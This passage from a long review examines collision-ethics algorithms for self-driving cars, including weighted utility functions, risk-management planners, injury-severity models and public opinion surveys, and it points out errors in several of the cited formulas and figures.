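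Millan Blanquel says that the rankings come from an engineering point of view and would benefit from more debate among philosophers, although some ethicists have discussed them. The rankings are the most defensible part of the system. The more serious problems arise in turning the rankings into code, and testing didn't reveal them because Millan Blanquel judged each result by whether it fitted the theory's top priority. Testing against cases with known answers, such as the one with two injuries and one death, would have shown that the distributive justice setting wasn't working as intended.

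### One function instead of a menu

Gros and colleagues avoid the menu by putting considerations from several theories into one formula. They call their approach augmented utilitarianism. It is meant to describe what a society values, without declaring any theory correct, and in its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

$$U(x)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(A_i(x))$$

Here *x* is a state of the world, each *A* is a moral attribute such as physical harm or legality, *u* converts the attribute into a value, and *w* is its weight. An owner of the Sheffield car chooses between theories, but she would have no such choice with this function. A government body would instead appoint people to represent society, and their views would shape the attributes. Later feedback could change the attributes and the weights.

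Gros and colleagues took their first list of attributes from medical ethics, which also deals with allocating scarce resources between people whose lives are at risk. They then asked 100 people, all under 35 and recruited on a university campus, to rate how relevant each attribute was in a series of traffic situations, from 1 (not at all relevant) to 5 (completely relevant). In one situation, the brakes of an empty self-driving car fail as a cashier and a lawyer are crossing the road. Each situation had a critical version, with a high probability of harm, and a non-critical one.

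| Attribute | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm, including to a victim's family | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Perceived vulnerability | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| Moral responsibility for the danger | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Fair innings (everyone's claim to a certain length of life) | 3.08 | 2.59 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Choosing by lottery | 2.39 | 2.03 |
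| Damage to the car itself | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

About half the participants thought the list was incomplete. Based on their suggestions, Gros and colleagues added energy efficiency and environmental harm, which covers animals, nature and property.

Asking people for their reasons is more informative than asking whom they would save. Someone who spares a child might be thinking of the child's vulnerability, the parents' grief or the years of life at stake, and these reasons would lead to different choices in other cases. Participants also gave written explanations, which often mentioned that a disabled person might be less able to get out of the way.

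A weighted sum would also handle scenario IIIB better than the Sheffield headcount. It can include both a small risk to two passengers and a large risk to a pedestrian, and it doesn't require first identifying which group is in the majority. But, like the distributive justice algorithm, it can't give priority to the worst-off person. Adding a fairness attribute would help only if it measured how the harm was distributed, and the ones on the list cover responsibility, legality, age and lotteries instead.

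The ratings are not weights either, and Gros and colleagues say that turning the findings into a working algorithm remains a challenge. A relevance score shows that people think a consideration matters, not how much of it they would trade for something else. If the critical scores were used as weights, and every attribute ran from 0 to 1, wrecking the car would count 44 per cent as much as the worst physical harm. But participants generally felt that protecting lives was far more important than protecting the car.

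Some weights would also have to change with the situation. Damage to the car was among the most relevant attributes in everyday driving but among the least relevant when lives were at stake, so Gros and colleagues suggest a separate function for critical situations. The car would then need a threshold for what counts as critical, and near it a slight change in the estimated danger could sharply change the car's behaviour, as happens with Evans and colleagues' car at its limit for severe injury. This jump could also be avoided by keeping the weights fixed and valuing physical harm highly enough to outweigh repair costs whenever the risk was serious.

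The list has no attribute for whether a person is inside or outside the car. "Self-preservation" in this study means the cost of repairing the vehicle, not the survival of its passengers. A function built from these attributes would treat passengers and pedestrians alike unless they differed in some other way, such as their responsibility for the danger. Society could add an attribute that favoured one group, but it would then have to choose a weight, which would serve the same purpose as the passenger weight on Contissa and colleagues' dial.

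## What changes when the car knows only probabilities?

The simulated car in Sheffield had exact information about where everyone was and what each manoeuvre would do, whereas a real car has only estimates. It might estimate a 90 per cent chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement and a 70 per cent chance that she will run into the road. Many critics therefore think that collision dilemmas are too rare, too certain and too simple to guide the design of a car. They usually have the trolley problem in mind, where every choice is certain to kill somebody.

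In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, Goodall (2016) accepts much of this. A car usually has more than two options, and experts can confidently predict the outcome of only the most catastrophic crashes. The outcome depends even on the passenger's age, since a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. Goodall still thinks dilemmas are useful for checking whether a rule gives absurd results, but he thinks the ethics of driving lies mostly in smaller choices, such as how much room to leave a pedestrian. If software favors some road users in those choices, others will suffer more crashes over enough miles.

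### Goodall's case for risk management

Risk management multiplies every kind of loss by its probability, as the utilitarian rule does with harm. In an example Goodall takes from a Google patent, a self-driving car is waiting behind a large truck that blocks its view of the traffic lights. Moving into the left lane would give it a better view but has several risks.

| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
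|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle in the left lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses its present view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses its present view | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| The move disrupts a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

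The penalties add up to 58, or 8 if the car had no plan to turn right. The car should change lanes if the better view is worth more than that. Goodall stresses that the magnitudes are only examples, and they are odd, since disrupting the turn counts nearly eight times as much as all four collision risks together. But he likes that anyone who disagrees with a number can find it and change it. After a crash, investigators could retrace the calculation.

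Risk management also gives the car an action to take in every situation. Goodall contrasts it with a system by the engineers Gerdes and Thornton, which gives priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then objects. If a car using that system were about to hit another vehicle, it might accelerate for a 1 per cent chance of avoiding the crash, even though braking would make the crash much milder.

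Simply multiplying the probability of death by a fixed value of life has its own problems. In 2015 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $9.4 million, but that figure is for comparing safety projects, and paying it doesn't entitle anyone to kill someone. Goodall suggests that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. This can be done, for example, by raising each person's probability of death to a power before adding. Squaring makes one person's 10 per cent risk count ten times as much as ten people's risks of 1 per cent each, though both come to 0.1 expected deaths.

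The higher the power, the closer the rule comes to maximin. In the four-pedestrian case, the car would swerve at every whole-number power up to 33 and brake only from 34 upwards. A programmer could therefore give much more weight to people in serious danger and still be far from Leben's rule.

### What trolley cases can still do

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, answers four arguments against using trolley cases.

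One objection to these dilemmas is that cars will never meet them. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich points out that a car slow enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to face a dilemma, while a car fast enough to face one may not have enough control to choose. Keeling replies that the dilemmas would still be relevant, just as the ideal gas law describes many real gases well although no real gas is ideal. He imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car could accelerate into him and deflect the skid, killing him and saving the crowd. Surely the car isn't required to do that, so reducing harm can't be the only thing that matters. This argument doesn't depend on how often motorcyclists skid towards crowds.

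Another argument is that choosing between risks differs in kind from choosing between certain outcomes. Keeling answers that a car can't maximise expected value until somebody has decided what is valuable, and that trolley cases help with this. His reply works well for the utilitarian rule but less well for rules about fairness, because some of them are sensitive to the probabilities themselves. Leximin saves the four pedestrians if the outcomes are certain but not if they are almost certain, so anyone who tested it only on trolley cases would misjudge how it behaves.

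The third argument is that engineers now rely on neural networks, which learn from data instead of following written rules. Keeling thinks this is decisive against collision algorithms such as Leben's, which also assume that the car knows how many people are at risk and how likely each is to survive. He wants philosophers to explain what matters in a collision and work with engineers on designs that reflect it. Keeling gives the argument too much weight, because a planner can use a neural network to predict where people will go and an explicit formula to choose between paths.

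Lastly, some critics say that society needs a compromise between people's values, not an answer from moral philosophy. Keeling agrees that a rule needs broad public acceptance, but denies that acceptance is enough, because the public could accept an immoral rule.

Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, also defends trolley cases, which he compares to laboratory experiments. He uses them to argue that a car should not swerve to avoid someone unless it can do so without putting others at risk. That rule is hard to follow when the car has only probabilities, because almost any swerve puts somebody at some risk. For example, a car that gives a cyclist an extra half metre moves that much closer to oncoming traffic. Lawlor's rule therefore needs a threshold below which a risk doesn't count.

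### How badly would each person be hurt?

To compare risks, a planner needs to know how likely each collision is and how much harm it would do. The engineers James Pickering and Keith Burnham deal with the question of harm in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*. In their scenario, a car has about 10 metres to brake before it hits either a wall or a group of pedestrians.

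For pedestrians, the measure of severity is the speed of the impact. For the car's occupants, it is how far the front of the car crumples. Pickering and Burnham calculate this by treating the car as a mass on a spring, which gives

$$d=v\sqrt{\frac{m}{k}}$$

where *v* is the impact speed, *m* the mass of the loaded car and *k* its stiffness, which they fitted to a crash simulation of a 2010 Toyota Yaris. Each measure has five levels, with weights of 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400, so that the worst injuries dominate. The software interpolates between levels, multiplies by the number of people and takes the path with the lower cost.

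| Speed before braking | Cost per pedestrian | Cost of wall, one occupant | Cost of wall, two occupants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s | 0.95 | 0.76 | 1.81 |
| 16 m/s | 13.4 | 16.0 | 38.0 |
| 20 m/s | 238 | 264 | 390 |

An empty car always hits the wall. With one occupant and one pedestrian, the car hits the wall at 12 m/s and the pedestrian at the two higher speeds. (The text of the paper has it hitting the wall at 16 m/s as well, which contradicts the figures.)

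The paper's costs for hitting the wall at 20 m/s are also wrong by its own method. With two occupants, the front crumples by 0.687 metres, which is 71 per cent of the way from the third level to the fourth. The cost is therefore 417 per occupant, or 834 for both, more than twice the printed 390. At the printed cost, the car would hit one pedestrian to avoid the wall but not two, while at the corrected cost it would hit three.

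The moral judgement lies in how the two scales are matched. The third level is an impact of about 15.6 m/s for a pedestrian and 0.578 metres of crumpling for an occupant, and an unladen Yaris crumples about that much when it hits a wall at 15.6 m/s. The model therefore treats a pedestrian and an occupant as about equally badly hurt at the same impact speed, although the crumple zone is designed to protect the occupant. Matching the scales differently would change how many pedestrians the rule allowed the car to hit.

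### The helmet problem

Goodall pointed out that a rule that minimises harm steers the car towards the better-protected of two motorcyclists. Leben replied that such dilemmas are too rare to give anyone a reason to ride without a helmet. That reply is weaker if cars manage small risks all the time.

Suppose a collision would do 0.4 units of harm to a rider with a helmet and 0.6 to a rider without one. A car passing between them would minimise expected harm by keeping slightly closer to the rider with the helmet. To equalise their expected harm instead, it would have to make her 1.5 times as likely to be hit as the other rider, so her helmet would no longer make her the safer of the two.

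Goodall suggests that the car should perhaps ignore who is wearing a helmet, so that careful riders keep the benefit of their care. He also worries about people who can't afford protection. A car that keeps extra distance behind vehicles that do unusual damage in a crash, which tend to be heavy, may have more of its crashes with small, cheap cars, and ignoring helmets would not prevent that.

### A planner that distributes risk

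Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that balances several principles in ordinary driving as well as emergencies. It takes four steps:

1. Generate many possible paths, and estimate every road user's risk on each.
2. Sort the paths into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above the maximum acceptable risk, and valid.
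3. Calculate a cost for each path in the best level available. For valid paths, the cost covers risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. Otherwise it covers risk alone.
4. Take the path with the lowest cost, then plan again at the next time step.

A neural network predicts each road user's most likely path and how uncertain the prediction is. From this the planner calculates the probability of a collision, *p*, at each moment. It multiplies *p* by the estimated harm, *H*, and takes the highest value along the path *u* as that road user's risk:

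$$R(u)=\max_t\,p_t(u)\,H_t(u)$$

It takes the highest value because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments aren't independent, so adding them up would count much of the danger twice.

Harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a road user's velocity. For road user A in a collision with B,

$$\Delta v_A=\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}\,\lVert \mathbf{v}_A-\mathbf{v}_B\rVert,\qquad H=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c_1\Delta v_A+c_{\text{area}}-c_0)}}$$

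where *m* is mass and **v** is velocity, so the part between the double bars is the speed of one road user relative to the other. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 14 m/s hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still, her speed changes by 13.3 m/s and the car's by 0.7. The second formula converts this into a number between 0 and 1, based on the probability of a serious injury. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash data, separately for people in vehicles and people without that protection. The model ignores age, sex and helmets.

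### Four principles and a cap

The first principle minimises total risk. For *n* road users, the planner calculates their average risk:

$$J_B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i$$

The *B* stands for Bayes, the name for this utilitarian principle in risk ethics. A vehicle counts as one road user, however many people are in it.

The equality principle penalises differences. It takes the average gap between the risks of every pair of road users:

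$$J_E=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j|$$

The third principle, which Geisslinger and colleagues call maximin, looks at the worst harm anyone could suffer on a path, whatever its probability:

$$J_M=\left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma},\qquad \gamma\ge 1$$

This rule differs from Leben's, which compares people's chances of survival. Harsanyi's objection about the flight to Chicago applies to this rule, because a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible injury counts as much as a certainty. The exponent *γ* reduces the term but doesn't make it depend on the probability.

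The fourth principle gives less weight to people who are responsible for the danger. Each road user has a responsibility score *r* of at least 0 and less than 1:

$$J_R=\sum_i r_iR_i$$

The score can reflect breaking traffic rules, driving a heavy vehicle, or having had more room to avoid the collision, as when one car runs into another from behind. To detect rule-breaking, the planner works out the area that each person could legally reach, and holds people responsible for possible collisions outside it. The complete risk cost is

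$$J_{\text{Risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-w_BJ_R$$

where each *w* is a weight. Geisslinger and colleagues say that using the same weight for the first and last terms stops the planner from raising a responsible person's risk for no benefit. As printed, the formula doesn't achieve this, because it divides total risk by the number of road users but doesn't divide the responsibility term. With four road users, someone with a score of 0.3 adds 0.25 times her risk to the first term and subtracts 0.3 times her risk in the last. Those two terms together then reward the planner for endangering her. Dividing the last term by *n* would solve the problem.

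Assigning the scores fairly is harder. In one of Lawlor's examples, a gust of wind blows two pedestrians off the pavement, and a car probably couldn't detect that they weren't to blame. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, but think that limited information shouldn't stop engineers from starting. Lawlor would have the car protect certain places, such as pavements, crossings and traffic islands, rather than judge people. Software can locate a pavement much more reliably than it can assign blame.

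The maximum acceptable risk applies separately from the weights. If overtaking cyclists would exceed it, the car has to stay behind them, however much time overtaking would save. The car may exceed the limit only if every other path is at least as bad. This will usually be true in an unavoidable collision, so the limit mainly governs ordinary driving.

### Three paths, three answers

Suppose a cyclist wobbles into the lane just ahead of a self-driving car with one passenger, while another car approaches in the opposite lane. The planner has three paths. It can squeeze past the cyclist, pass more widely over the centre line, or brake behind the cyclist, which makes a collision likelier but much slower. These invented figures give each collision probability multiplied by the harm:

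| | Squeeze past | Pass widely | Brake behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 | 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 | 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Passenger's risk | 0 | 0.08 × 0.50 = 0.04 | 0 |
| Oncoming driver's risk | 0 | 0.08 × 0.50 = 0.04 | 0 |
| Average risk | **0.027** | 0.040 | 0.033 |
| Average difference | 0.053 | **0** | 0.067 |
| Worst possible harm | 0.80 | 0.80 | **0.20** |

Minimising total risk means squeezing past, equality means passing widely, and maximin means braking. With equal weights and *γ* = 1, the costs of these three paths are 0.88, 0.84 and 0.30, so the car brakes. Maximin has the most influence despite the equal weights, because its term leaves out the probability of a collision, which makes the other two terms small. In this example, *γ* would have to rise to about 12.6 before the car chose a different path.

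The case of the four pedestrians shows the method in a better light. If each collision is certain and harm is the probability of death, the terms are:

| | Brake | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.762 | 0.206 |
| Average difference | 0.376 | 0.392 |
| Worst possible harm | 0.950 | 0.990 |
| Total with equal weights | 2.088 | 1.588 |

Equality and maximin both slightly favour braking, but total risk strongly favours swerving, so the car swerves. It would brake only if equality and maximin each had about ten times the weight of total risk. A difference of four percentage points decides the case under Leben's rule, but it counts as small when the three principles are weighed against each other.

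### Making everyone worse off

The equality term has a serious flaw. It is zero whenever everyone faces the same risk, however high, so a car that minimised this term alone would choose a path that put everyone in equally grave danger over one that put a single person in slight danger. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection.

Adding the other principles doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the only road users are a pedestrian and a passenger, and the worst possible harm is the same on both paths. On the first path, the pedestrian has a risk of 0.10 and the passenger has none. On the second, both have a risk of 0.11. If the average risk and the difference between the two risks are weighted equally, the first path scores 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 and the second scores 0.11 + 0 = 0.11. The planner picks the lower total, so it takes the second path, which is worse for both of them.

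The same thing can happen with any number of road users. Slightly raising the lowest risk, by an amount *δ*, increases the average by *δ*/*n* but reduces the average difference by 2*δ*/*n*. Raising the safest person's risk therefore improves the planner's score whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on total risk. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their simulations, which puts the weight on equality above that threshold.

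They give those weights only as an example and leave the real values, including the maximum acceptable risk, to a social consensus that user studies could inform. They also suggest that countries, cultures or even individuals might want different emphases. But owners who chose the weights would be setting other people's risks as well as their own, as they do with Contissa and colleagues' dial. The levelling-down objection is also a reason to reject some weights, even if a survey supports them.

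According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo objected in 2023 that the planner takes some principles out of context and that its principles can directly oppose each other. The conflict alone isn't a defect, because the weights are meant to settle it. The objection about context is stronger, at least for maximin, which Rawls intended for the institutions of a society.

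### Two thousand simulated drives

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations in the United States, Europe and China. Some scenarios were recordings of real traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. The other road users didn't react to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility term.

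Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison used the 100 highest values for each group. The ethical and selfish planners, which both considered risk, lowered it for everyone compared with the standard planner. They put the car itself at similar risk, but the ethical planner put other road users at significantly lower risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than other people because a collision would hurt them more.

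In the accidents that actually happened in the simulations, total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of accidents and to inaccuracies in their risk model. That may be right, but the main result still depends on the planner's own risk estimates, and a planner designed to reduce estimated risk to others should do well on that measure.

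The Technical University of Munich, where the planner was developed, said in February 2023 that tests so far had been in simulation and that it would test the software on real roads in its research car, EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

### Learning to share risk

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, use the same principles to train a car by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties. Their system, EthicAR, earns rewards for driving smoothly and making progress, while keeping an ethical cost below a fixed limit. The cost combines total risk, equality and maximin. Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so training repeats them more often.

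Li and Okhrin trained the software on 1,300 real traffic scenarios recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo and tested it on 75 others. For comparison, they trained a selfish version to limit only the risk to its own car. A standard version with no penalty for risk had an average risk of 0.082 for the car and 0.398 for others.

| Cost limit | Car's risk, selfish | Car's risk, ethical | Others' risk, selfish | Others' risk, ethical |
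|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.099 | 0.071 |
| 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.031 | 0.157 | 0.088 |
| 1.00 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.119 | 0.099 |

The ethical version was safer for others at every limit, and safer for its own passengers at the two stricter ones. In one scenario it stayed behind a cyclist on a narrow road with heavy oncoming traffic, where the other versions tried to overtake. The comparison may not be fair, because the two versions limit different quantities, and a limit of 0.60 could be much stricter for one than for the other. The results also varied widely between scenarios, and in simpler versions of the software the ethical setting sometimes put others at more risk than the selfish one.

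Their estimate of collision probability also leaves out some risks, because the software counts a risk only if the car's planned position overlaps the other road user's most likely position. A path that misses a cyclist's most likely position by ten centimetres therefore has an estimated risk of zero. The ethical cost is an explicit formula, but the trained network that chooses the path is not, so the software loses some of the transparency that Goodall valued.

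### Risk as other people see it

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, by Leon Tolksdorf and colleagues, describes a planner that estimates how uncertain other road users are about the car's next move and includes this in the risk from their point of view. The Munich planner leaves this uncertainty out. For example, a car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may be following a definite path that the other driver can't predict. Tolksdorf and colleagues also say that the Munich planner ignores differences in how badly a collision hurts each side. This criticism is unfair, because the Munich planner's harm model depends on mass and protection.

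Tolksdorf and colleagues tested a car with three settings. The egoistic setting minimises risk from the car's perspective, the altruistic one minimises it from everyone else's, and the collective one minimises the average of the two. The tests covered 683 CommonRoad scenarios, with three levels of uncertainty about the car's movements.

Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic setting had the worst overall results. It put the car at much greater risk, often without making other people much safer than the collective setting did. This is further evidence against the extreme settings on Contissa and colleagues' dial, this time from situations at junctions, in merging lanes and on motorways where no death was inevitable.

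The collective car also merged into a narrow gap between two other drivers when they had a good idea of what it would do, but slowed down and waited for a larger gap when they didn't. On a real road, waiting might prevent a startled driver from braking or swerving. The simulation couldn't test this, because the other vehicles followed fixed paths whatever the car did. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the level of uncertainty by hand, and models that could estimate it on the road are still at an early stage.

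## What do people want such a car to do?

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights in their planner to a social consensus, and Evans and colleagues want surveys to inform their valences. Researchers have been asking the public about collision rules since 2015, and the answers depend a good deal on the question. People generally think a car should save the greater number, even if that means sacrificing its passenger, but many would rather buy one that protects them. This conflict seems weaker when people distribute small risks instead of certain deaths.

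### Approving of a car and buying it

The best-known evidence comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016), which reports six online surveys of Americans. Participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and earned 25 cents each. The deaths in every scenario were certain.

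| Survey | Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians? | 23% approved for one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely would you be to buy the car, from 1 to 100, if a relative were riding with you? | Median of 50 for a car that protects passengers, 19 for one that minimises deaths |
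| 4 | 267 | How many of 100 points would you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten people? | Median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for buying one |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce the sacrifice? | Average agreement below the midpoint in every version |
| 6 | 393 | How likely would you be to buy a car if the government regulated this choice? | Median of 21, against 59 without regulation |

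The moral judgements fit the utilitarian rule best. A car following the altruist rule would sacrifice its passenger for a single pedestrian, and only 23 per cent of participants approved of that. Approval was strong once the car could save five or more, so on Contissa and colleagues' dial the typical participant gave the passenger a weight between 1 and 5. In the running example the car switches from swerving to braking at a weight of 3.84, which is inside that range, so these answers don't show whether the typical participant would want it to swerve or brake for the four pedestrians. They don't test maximin either, because leximin also saves the greater number when the deaths are certain.

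The answers about buying point towards the egoist rule. But even the protective car scored only 50, so some of the reluctance was probably about self-driving cars in general.

Who was in the car also mattered. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) interprets the third survey as showing that people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred to buy the utilitarian car, and points out that most cars carry only the driver. It adds that a utilitarian car carrying four people would sacrifice them only if at least four pedestrians were in danger. Buyers therefore seem to fear the utilitarian rule most when their family is with them, even though the car is then least likely to sacrifice its passengers.

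Later studies have found a similar gap. In a 2023 study by Joo and Kim, reported in *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025), people rated utilitarian cars as more ethical and better for society than selfish ones, but their individual preferences didn't match those ratings. In Sui's 2023 study of 460 people, participants were reluctant to sacrifice themselves for five others, but chose to save the greater number when only pedestrians were in danger. They preferred a "hybrid" program that combined the two attitudes, both when asked how cars should be designed and when asked which they would buy. The hybrid seems much like egoist mode on the dial, which also saves the greater number when the passenger is safe either way.

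People may be less selfish when driving a car than when choosing one to buy. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, had people drive a car in virtual reality and included a situation that called for self-sacrifice. Participants generally spared as many people as they could. But a virtual death does not harm the driver, so this is weak evidence of what anyone would do on a real road.

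### Forty million choices

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories for *The Moral Machine Experiment*. Visitors to their website saw pairs of crash outcomes, each killing one to five characters, and clicked on the one they preferred. Of the nine preferences the researchers measured, the preference for saving more lives was among the three strongest, and the one for saving pedestrians over passengers was the second weakest.

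Anyone could take part, and most of those who gave their details were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the US population, the preference between pedestrians and passengers was the only one whose direction or rank changed, so it would be unwise to base an altruist rule on that preference.

A more basic criticism is that visitors had to choose a side. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, put similar questions to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, and let about half of them answer that the car should treat both groups equally. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women, but 97.9 per cent of those who could choose equal treatment did so. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question, including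 the one about passengers and pedestrians, except the choice between more and fewer lives.

In a reply printed with Bigman and Gray's article, Awad and colleagues object that the first two answers mentioned killing and the third did not. They suggest that fewer people would have chosen a car that "should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had used more neutral wording in a second study, and support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 percentage points on half the questions.

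Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from 585,531 visitors who used sliders to state how much each feature should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. These visitors still strongly favoured saving more lives, but their most common position was to treat passengers and pedestrians equally. Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced the final answer. Even so, both methods support saving the greater number and give little reason to favour passengers or pedestrians. This roughly matches the impartial setting on the dial.

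### From certain deaths to small risks

*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024) describes experiments on 1,011 Americans that added uncertainty to the trolley problem. When a trolley was certain to kill five people unless someone diverted it towards one, 92 per cent wanted to divert it. When the five had a 1 per cent chance of getting out of the way, 91 per cent did.

That second case is close to a direct test of Leben's rule, although Krügel doesn't present it as one. The lowest chance of survival is 1 per cent if the trolley continues and 0 if it turns, so under maximin it should continue towards the five. Nine out of ten participants would divert it instead. That share fell gradually as the five people's chances improved, reaching 49 per cent when they had an 80 per cent chance of survival. Krügel finds it notable that there was still no clear majority for sparing the one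 person. But a 20 per cent risk to five people is one expected death, the same as on the other track, so the utilitarian rule would lead one to expect an even split.

In another experiment, an empty self-driving car had to expose either five road workers or one to a risk of no more than 1 per cent. People gave almost the same answers as for the trolley. Small probabilities alone therefore don't seem to change how people judge risks to strangers.

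Krügel and Uhl (2022), in a paper also called *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, studied how people choose when they share the risk. They showed people in Germany a self-driving car travelling between two other vehicles, and let them move it left or right in 99 small steps. Moving towards one vehicle made a collision with it more likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The chance of any collision was lowest in the middle, so a passenger who cared only about herself would have stayed there.

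On average, participants steered closer to the car with fewer people in it, by about two steps for each extra person in the fuller car. They did much the same whether their own car was empty or they imagined riding in it. In a follow-up, 51 people had to put the car where they would be safest, and on average they placed it almost exactly in the middle. Participants in the main survey are therefore unlikely to have accepted the extra risk by mistake.

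The participants' altruism was probably real, but they accepted very little extra risk to themselves. Suppose that a car in the middle has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting each neighbour, and that moving slightly to the right changes this to 0.91 in a million for the car on the left and 1.10 in a million for the car on the right. If the left-hand car holds five people and the right-hand car holds one, the move raises the passenger's own risk from 2.00 to 2.01 in a million and lowers expected deaths in the other two cars from 6.00 to 5.65 in a million. A passenger who valued her own life 30 times as much as a stranger's would still make that move. But she would move the car less far than if it were empty, whereas Krügel and Uhl found no significant difference between the two cases.

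Only 1,807 of 4,104 people passed the two questions that checked whether they understood the task, so the survey may overrepresent careful reasoners. When the car was empty, participants who solved a short reasoning puzzle gave more weight to the number of people in each vehicle. Because the results are averages, they don't show how many participants were willing to take a risk for others.

*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) extended the work to eight countries and almost 11,000 people. Preferences were very similar across cultures. In every country, the vast majority weighed how severe an accident would be as well as how likely it was. Respondents in the German survey had given cyclists a little extra room, but respondents in the eight countries did not give them more than their greater vulnerability would justify.

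Krügel and Uhl report that the conflict Bonnefon and colleagues found disappears in all eight countries when people judge everyday risks. That may be too strong a conclusion, because the original conflict was between approving of a car and buying it, and the German participants only chose where the car should drive. Bonnefon and colleagues' participants also approved of self-sacrifice when they imagined being on board. To test whether the conflict disappears, researchers would have to ask people whether they would buy a car that takes small risks for others or one that doesn't.

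### What specialists think

The people who design these cars may see the problem differently. For *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 specialists, of whom 33 had worked directly on developing self-driving cars and three worked for regulators. In one scenario, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls into the road, and the car can either hit it, killing the car's occupant, or swerve onto the pavement, killing a pedestrian. The interviewers then changed details, for example by adding people or putting someone on the wrong side of the road, to see what would change each specialist's mind.

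Eight specialists changed their answers to both scenarios, six changed only their answer to the first, and two changed only their answer to the second. Thirteen kept their original answers, and 11 wavered without committing themselves. Milford and colleagues describe the remaining six as evasive. That seems a little harsh, since one of them wanted the car to distribute risk according to several principles, which is a reasonable objection to a question with only two answers.

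Seventeen specialists mentioned the number of lives, the most common reason for changing or keeping an answer. Some were thinking of engineering as much as ethics, since a group's movements are harder to predict than one person's. One specialist doubted that a small difference in numbers was enough, but could accept a bus killing one person to save everyone on board.

Ten specialists put great weight on traffic rules. One said, "roads are for cars, and the pedestrian way is for pedestrians". Ten also mentioned responsibility. Eight of these would not swerve onto the pavement no matter how many people were in the car, because the occupants had chosen the risk of travelling and the pedestrian had not. One would not swerve even if there were children in the car, because their parents had accepted the danger for them.

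Only three specialists insisted on always protecting the occupant. One argued that society doesn't blame human drivers for saving themselves and should treat cars the same way. Another expected manufacturers to put their passengers first. Eight specialists gave absolute priority to the person outside the car. But the pedestrian in this scenario was on the pavement, so those eight may have been defending uninvolved bystanders, as Hübner and White do, rather than everyone outside the car.

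The interviewees were mostly from Western countries, and each faced different follow-up questions, so the counts can't be used to judge how strongly the profession holds any of these views. Milford and colleagues suspect that some specialists who reasoned as observers about numbers would become more selfish if they imagined themselves in the car.

### Why judging differs from buying

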